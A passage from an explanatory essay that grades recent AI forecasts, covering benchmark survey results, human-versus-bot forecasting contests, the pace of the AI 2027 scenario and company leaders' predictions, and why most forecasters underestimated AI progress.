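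The outcomes are a little uncertain. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a newer, untested model might have scored higher. OSWorld's organisers kept changing its tasks during 2025, and about one in ten depended on live web pages, so the year-end score was for a slightly different test from the one respondents had in mind.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from "low" to "medium" for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for models acting autonomously, and 30% for a rise from "medium" to "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

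A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. OpenAI also redefined the weapons category, and in May AI Digest expected to leave that question unresolved too. The organisers eventually resolved it as "yes". Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the original condition of giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. A stricter judge could have excluded the question, and the two remaining forecasts, which gave 60% and 65% to events that happened, would then look fairly good.

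Respondents made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The questionnaire gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the error, and underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

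Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions with numerical answers was about 77%, which is close to 80%, but with so few questions, one more surprise like revenue would have lowered it noticeably.

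People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better or worse than people who expected it later. This agrees with the XPT, where short-run accuracy had no clear link with beliefs about the long run. AI Digest has since run a survey for 2026, which can't be fully scored until the year ends.

### When AI would beat human forecasters

LEAP's panel has also predicted when AI will forecast better than people. The question used ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Some of its questions come from standard data series, such as share prices, and the others from prediction markets and similar platforms.

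The institute published the answers on 23 February 2026. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI beating the superforecasters' benchmark, compared with 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to that word in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many of the superforecasters who gave an early date argued that the milestone would mean little. They pointed out that AI has an advantage on questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. The human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. New systems also join every two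 weeks, and with enough attempts one of them might pass by luck. The full report covered these doubts, but the summary reduced them to a remark that people debated the achievement's significance.

Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest here, but the complaint is fair, since someone can expect AI to pass a test soon because the test is easy. The objection doesn't change the superforecasters' forecast of 2028, though, because the question was about ForecastBench.

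*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports that by July 2026 the best systems, made by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

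*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a linear extrapolation of ForecastBench scores from October 2025, which predicted that AI would draw level in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI drew level about four months earlier than predicted, within that range. LEAP's question remains open because it requires AI to win, not just draw level, but 2030 now looks late.

Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. It also raised the possibility that AI systems copy the current market price, which they may see when answering market questions. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* compares 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices they saw and finds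 that 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. A system can evidently rank high on these questions without adding anything to what traders already know.

### Metaculus's contests between people and bots

Metaculus runs a better test, because people and AI answer the same questions within days of each other. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a group of bots answered 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could talk to one another. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so lucky guesses on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

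For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

where each *p* is a team's probability for "yes". A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0. On a question where the professionals gave 70% to what then happened, that corresponds to about 57% from the bots. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, as *FutureEval Spring Results* reports, which corresponds to a little over 69%.

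Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier contests as evidence that professionals led bots by a large margin. That was true of the results then available, but on 2 September Wilson (2026) published the spring figures in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, put the bots at −0.26. Neither the spring gap nor the summer gap is statistically significant. If the spring gap were real and the scores stayed as variable, detecting it at the usual significance standard would take about 830 shared questions.

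Nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to a team didn't help; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

*AI forecasting in 2026* also reports an extrapolation for Metaculus in which simple bots that run a single prompt overtake the professionals around June 2027. This isn't closely comparable to the 2026 result, because the teams that matched the professionals that year consisted of the best bots available, many with elaborate research systems.

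The Metaculus Cup is a contest open to anyone. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but compares the Cup to an exhibition match. With so many entrants, winning a single season takes luck as well as skill.

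Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, but the evidence that they beat them consists of one Cup and a few rankings without a clear margin.

### Twenty forecasts and far fewer tests

The table below has twenty rows, but they aren't twenty separate tests of forecasters' judgment. FrontierMath and company revenue each appear twice, and three of the XPT's four AI rows are about mathematics or exams. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. If *n* results each have a correlation of *ρ* with every other, their average is worth about as much as

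$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. For twenty results that is about four if the correlation is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasters' errors, but either figure is more realistic than twenty. The row about public concern is probably the most independent, and it is one of only two where the forecast was clearly too high.

| Question | Group | Forecast | Outcome |
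|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | XPT experts; superforecasters | 21.4%; 9.3% | Happened |
| MMLU score reached | XPT experts; superforecasters | 25%; 7.2% | Happened |
| QuALITY score reached | XPT experts; superforecasters | 43.5%; 20.1% | Happened |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | XPT experts; superforecasters | 8.6%; 2.3% | Happened |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | LEAP experts; public | 75%; 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
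| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts; superforecasters; public | 3.4; 3.5; 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours, still open |
| AI-assisted work hours, 2025 | LEAP experts | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | LEAP superforecasters; experts; public | 2028; 2030; 2033 | About level in July 2026, still open |
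| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises cybersecurity rating | AI Digest respondents | 60% | Happened |
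| OpenAI raises autonomy rating | AI Digest respondents | 65% | Happened |
| OpenAI raises weapons rating | AI Digest respondents | 30% | Happened, under a revised category |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans most concerned about technology | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |

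## Why most forecasts were too slow, and which came closest

Some groups underestimated AI progress much more than others. In October 2026 Todd compared their forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected too much, though in his view not by a lot. He says that someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

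Todd started with his own predictions. In March 2025 he published an article on whether human-level AI might arrive by 2030, with rough figures for what AI would manage by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He counts about three of those as on track and three or four as too slow. In August he joined LEAP's panel and made five formal but hurried forecasts, which he could compare with other people's answers to the same questions. Three are within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too slow. He then added some well-known forecasts by others, including the AI researchers' date for solving a famous mathematical problem.

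This way of choosing makes slow forecasts easier to find, because AI progress by 2026 can already show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but not that it was too high. Questions about the end of 2025 avoid this problem, but he had few of them. He also picked the remarks and forecasts after seeing what happened, and there is no agreed list of company leaders' predictions. Critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating company hype, so he had some reason to welcome the finding that it was too cautious. His ranking is a reasonable first estimate, but another analyst could draw up a different list and get a different order.

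### How fast events followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was one of the boldest forecasts, and Todd rates it among the most accurate. It describes AI automating AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were somewhat later.

Two of them graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. The pace multiplier compares two lengths of time:

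$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time to reach a level in the scenario}}{\text{time to reach it in reality}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, a leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is about 42% of the scenario's pace (2.5/6). This is close to the 44% that Lifland mentions in a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts. At a steady 75% of the scenario's pace, an event set one year into the scenario would take 16 months.

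The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario, averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating. They got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for averaging by category is sensible, but the choice of method affects the figure about as much as six months of new data.

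The project put the pace of "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, at only 17%, because its forecasters had since decided that they had overestimated uplift at the scenario's starting date. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. Kokotajlo explained at Second Thoughts that uplift had risen about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower start.

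In August the project put the pace at 70–90%, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65% because some old predictions had been dropped, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). One of the dropped predictions was among the scenario's worst misses. It had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The August review also found that China had apparently not merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The largest error was about how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem.

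An outside count had similar results. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 53 predictions and rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. Only four were behind, but 13 were "emerging", a debatable label, and nine were not yet testable. The 27 make up 51% of all the predictions, or 61% of the testable ones.

By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters care about this measure most, and in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November. The five-month lead is very uncertain, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from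 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, although the group is known for expecting fast progress, it had apparently underestimated the speedup over those three months.

### What company leaders promised

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within twelve. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. Seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the figure was true even inside Anthropic.

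Amodei's prediction may have come true at Anthropic about four months late. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the company's share of AI-written code at "pretty much 100%", though Cherny has an obvious interest in the product's reputation.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested in March 2026 that AI might by then be writing at least 90% of new lines of code worldwide. It argues that this share is misleading, because people were using AI to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many in new programs, AI writes 90% of all code without replacing any of the programmers' work. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true without the effect on programmers' jobs that some people may have taken it to predict.

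Other predictions failed more clearly. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) reports that in May 2024 Elon Musk, asked how long it would be until human-level AI, answered "Next year". It had not arrived by the end of 2025. Todd's rule of thumb would allow up to three times as long, until early 2029, and such a wide margin makes the rule hard to disprove.

OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. But Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a very similar prediction in their own scenario, that AIs in 2025 would work more like employees, as fairly accurate. By then, programmers were handing over hours of work to agents, but most other office workers weren't. The Ledger is meant to collect the loudest predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came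 true. Its list is useful for checking particular claims but is weak evidence of how leaders forecast in general, because it seldom includes cautious remarks.

### Expecting the slower trend to return

AI progress sped up in 2024, and through 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd says this was a big reason for his early errors, because he often settled on a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

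Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, left a clear record of the same hesitation. In January 2026 the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 4.8 hours. If a time horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Doubling every six months, roughly the long-run rate, would take it to about 19 hours in a year, and doubling every four months would take it to about 38. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she raised her forecast for the end of 2026 from a little under 20 hours to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. Counted in doublings, 24 hours is only about a third of the way from the slow trend to the fast one.

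By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one doubling short of her forecast with ten months to go. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also found in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models were continuing the fast trend, and they shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

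There is good evidence for this explanation where forecasters wrote down their reasoning, but it can't account for older errors. The XPT's participants underestimated AI in 2022, and the researchers who expected a famous mathematical proof in about 2050 made that forecast in 2023, so neither group could have been expecting a return to the pace before 2024.

### Adding percentage points

Todd also blames a mistake in arithmetic. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and adds two points a year will predict scores that are far too low.

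Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve: slow at first, quick in the middle, and slow again near the top. On the simplest such curve, the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor in each period:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204, and a score of 4% has odds of 0.0417, so the odds have slightly more than doubled. The same step looks very different from other starting points:

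| Starting score | Score after the same step in odds |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

Doubling the score gives Todd's 20%, and using odds gives 18.5%. The two methods give similar results at low scores, but doubling fails above 50% because a score can't exceed 100%.

FrontierMath, on which AI reached about 41% at the end of 2025, shows how much this matters in practice. Someone who wanted to extend the past year's progress by another year had to decide whether the starting score was 2%, from before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, or 24%, from just after. These are the resulting forecasts for the end of 2026:

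| Score a year earlier | Adding the same percentage points | Multiplying the odds by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

AI scored 94% by September 2026. Thinking in odds helps, but the choice of starting score matters more than the arithmetic. The arithmetic mistake probably caused its largest errors when scores were still very low.

Assuming that progress follows an S-curve can also make forecasts too high. Epoch AI found that some respondents to the survey about 2025 expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly because they had reached the steep part of the curve. The group's forecast of 88% was seven points too high. Between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's problems probably have faults, and in Epoch AI's tests all the models together had solved only 87%. Progress slows much sooner on a curve that levels off near 90% than on one that goes to 100%,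 and a forecaster may not know which curve the scores are following until they stop rising.

### Test questions and original work

Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He says one reason was that an AI could do well on hard problems with known answers and still be unable to discover anything new, which was a reasonable view in 2025. He also hadn't expected AI to come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath so soon.

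When a forecaster has two doubts like these, the probabilities multiply. To take invented numbers, someone who gave a near-perfect test score by 2027 a 35% chance, and original proofs a 20% chance if that happened, would give both together a 7% chance. So two moderately pessimistic estimates can leave a forecaster almost certain that AI won't do both. The events of autumn 2026 proved both doubts wrong in mathematics.

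The gap is often real outside mathematics. In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance each of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. She graded these forecasts as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, finished a Pokémon game and probably made a simple story game. It had also produced enough new mathematics that she considered her forecast about a publishable paper beaten "in spirit". But she found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party by itself, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

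Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of the year. Four had arguably been done after about 60% of the period, which is roughly 30% faster than she had predicted if such results arrive evenly. That is at the low end of her own estimate of 30–50%. The faster progress was mostly in mathematics and games, and only three tasks count as done if AI must write up the paper itself.

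AI companies' own data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes in the scenario with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI's use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those in either company's data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scenario's figures are for METR's tidy software tasks and the companies' are for messier research work. But the gap is still a strong reason not to treat a benchmark forecast as a forecast about work.

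The forecasters' mistake was to assume the gap was wide everywhere. It was small in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and an AI can make thousands of attempts, but it remains large where success depends on caterers, guests and judgment.

### Habits from geopolitics

Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics, where dramatic change is rare and forecasters do well by starting from the assumption that little will happen. The same assumption would produce forecasts that are too low for a technology that improves severalfold each year.

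In the XPT, superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. This is some evidence that they were cautious in general, not simply ignorant about AI. But ignorance probably played a part too, and four related test results aren't enough to separate the two causes.

The results of a Metaculus contest are harder to explain by general caution, which would have made all the forecasts too low. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of 111 AI questions from the contest, 69 of which had clear outcomes by June 2023. According to the analysis, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, in some economic indicators.

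Superforecasters also seem to have changed, giving earlier dates than the experts on two of LEAP's questions. Todd may be right that they were slowest over the whole 18 months, but if so, they were able to become less cautious once they had seen enough progress.

### Jobs, growth and adoption

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. He wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as usual for a while. Being right about this deserves less credit than it might seem to, because "no large change in GDP" is nearly always a safe forecast for 18 months. Still, the people who underestimated AI's test scores didn't underestimate everything about AI.

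Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. Cotra similarly reports at Planned Obsolescence that in the survey about 2025 she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

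AI companies could beat every sales forecast without visibly affecting national statistics, because even $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of the American economy. Spending on AI also shows that customers find it useful or hope to, but it doesn't show that AI does their work.

Forecasts that AI would replace people have often been too fast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17%, to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's forecast was about AI's abilities, but the Ledger grades him on radiologist employment. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on both, and it would have been bad advice even if AI had become better at reading scans by the time he predicted.

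A longer record suggests that forecasts go wrong most often when they depend on dealmakers and governments. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, nearly all for the following year, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In an analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on what the industry would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. Many of the misses came true later. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. Because the report grades itself and often chooses unlikely events, these percentages can't be compared with other forecasters' scores.

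### Benchmarks that are about to fall

Benchmark designers want tests that current models do badly on but that better models could pass within a decade. Organisers of forecasting surveys choose from these tests, so their questions cover whatever AI is likely to learn next. This may be why scores rise so fast. For example, FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored much higher on it than earlier models had.

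Similarly, Cotra says she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to describe, and that AI tends to be better at such tasks. AI companies also train their models for the popular tests. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

This selection can't by itself explain why forecasts were too low, since forecasters knew which benchmarks they were forecasting and could have looked up how quickly AI had improved on earlier ones. But if AI beats forecasts on 20 tests that people chose because it was close to passing them, that is weak evidence that it will also beat forecasts on house wiring or weddings. A fairer sample would include tasks chosen without regard to what AI can nearly do, as some of ESPAI's older tasks were.

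### Correcting without overshooting

Forecasters can correct for being too slow by predicting faster progress, but the size of the correction depends on progress continuing as it has. A forecaster who switches from a six-month doubling time to a four-month one predicts an eightfold increase in a year instead of a fourfold one. If progress then falls back to the slower rate, the corrected forecast will be twice the actual level after one year and four times the actual level after two.

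Such reversals have happened before. According to Open Philanthropy, a review of 64 Metaculus questions in 2021 found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster AI progress than occurred. Anyone who responded by predicting slower progress would have done worse on benchmarks over the next two years. Alexander found no overall bias toward predicting progress too early or too late in the 2016 survey.

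*AI 2027* has revised its expected dates in both directions, making them later over 2025, then earlier in April 2026 and much earlier in November. In February its forecast was still that slower growth in computing power and research staff would hold progress back, but by November its assessment was that AI itself was speeding progress up. Either effect could be stronger in 2027, so a fixed correction based on the past 18 months would assume that one of them will outweigh the other.

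Widening the range is a safer correction than making the central estimate faster. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and he considered the ranges far too narrow before any of the outcomes were known (Carlini, 2025). He could judge this early because when two people's ranges don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how a wide range can help. Her central estimate of 24 hours was too close to the old trend, but her 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours included both the slow trend's 19 hours and the fast trend's 38.
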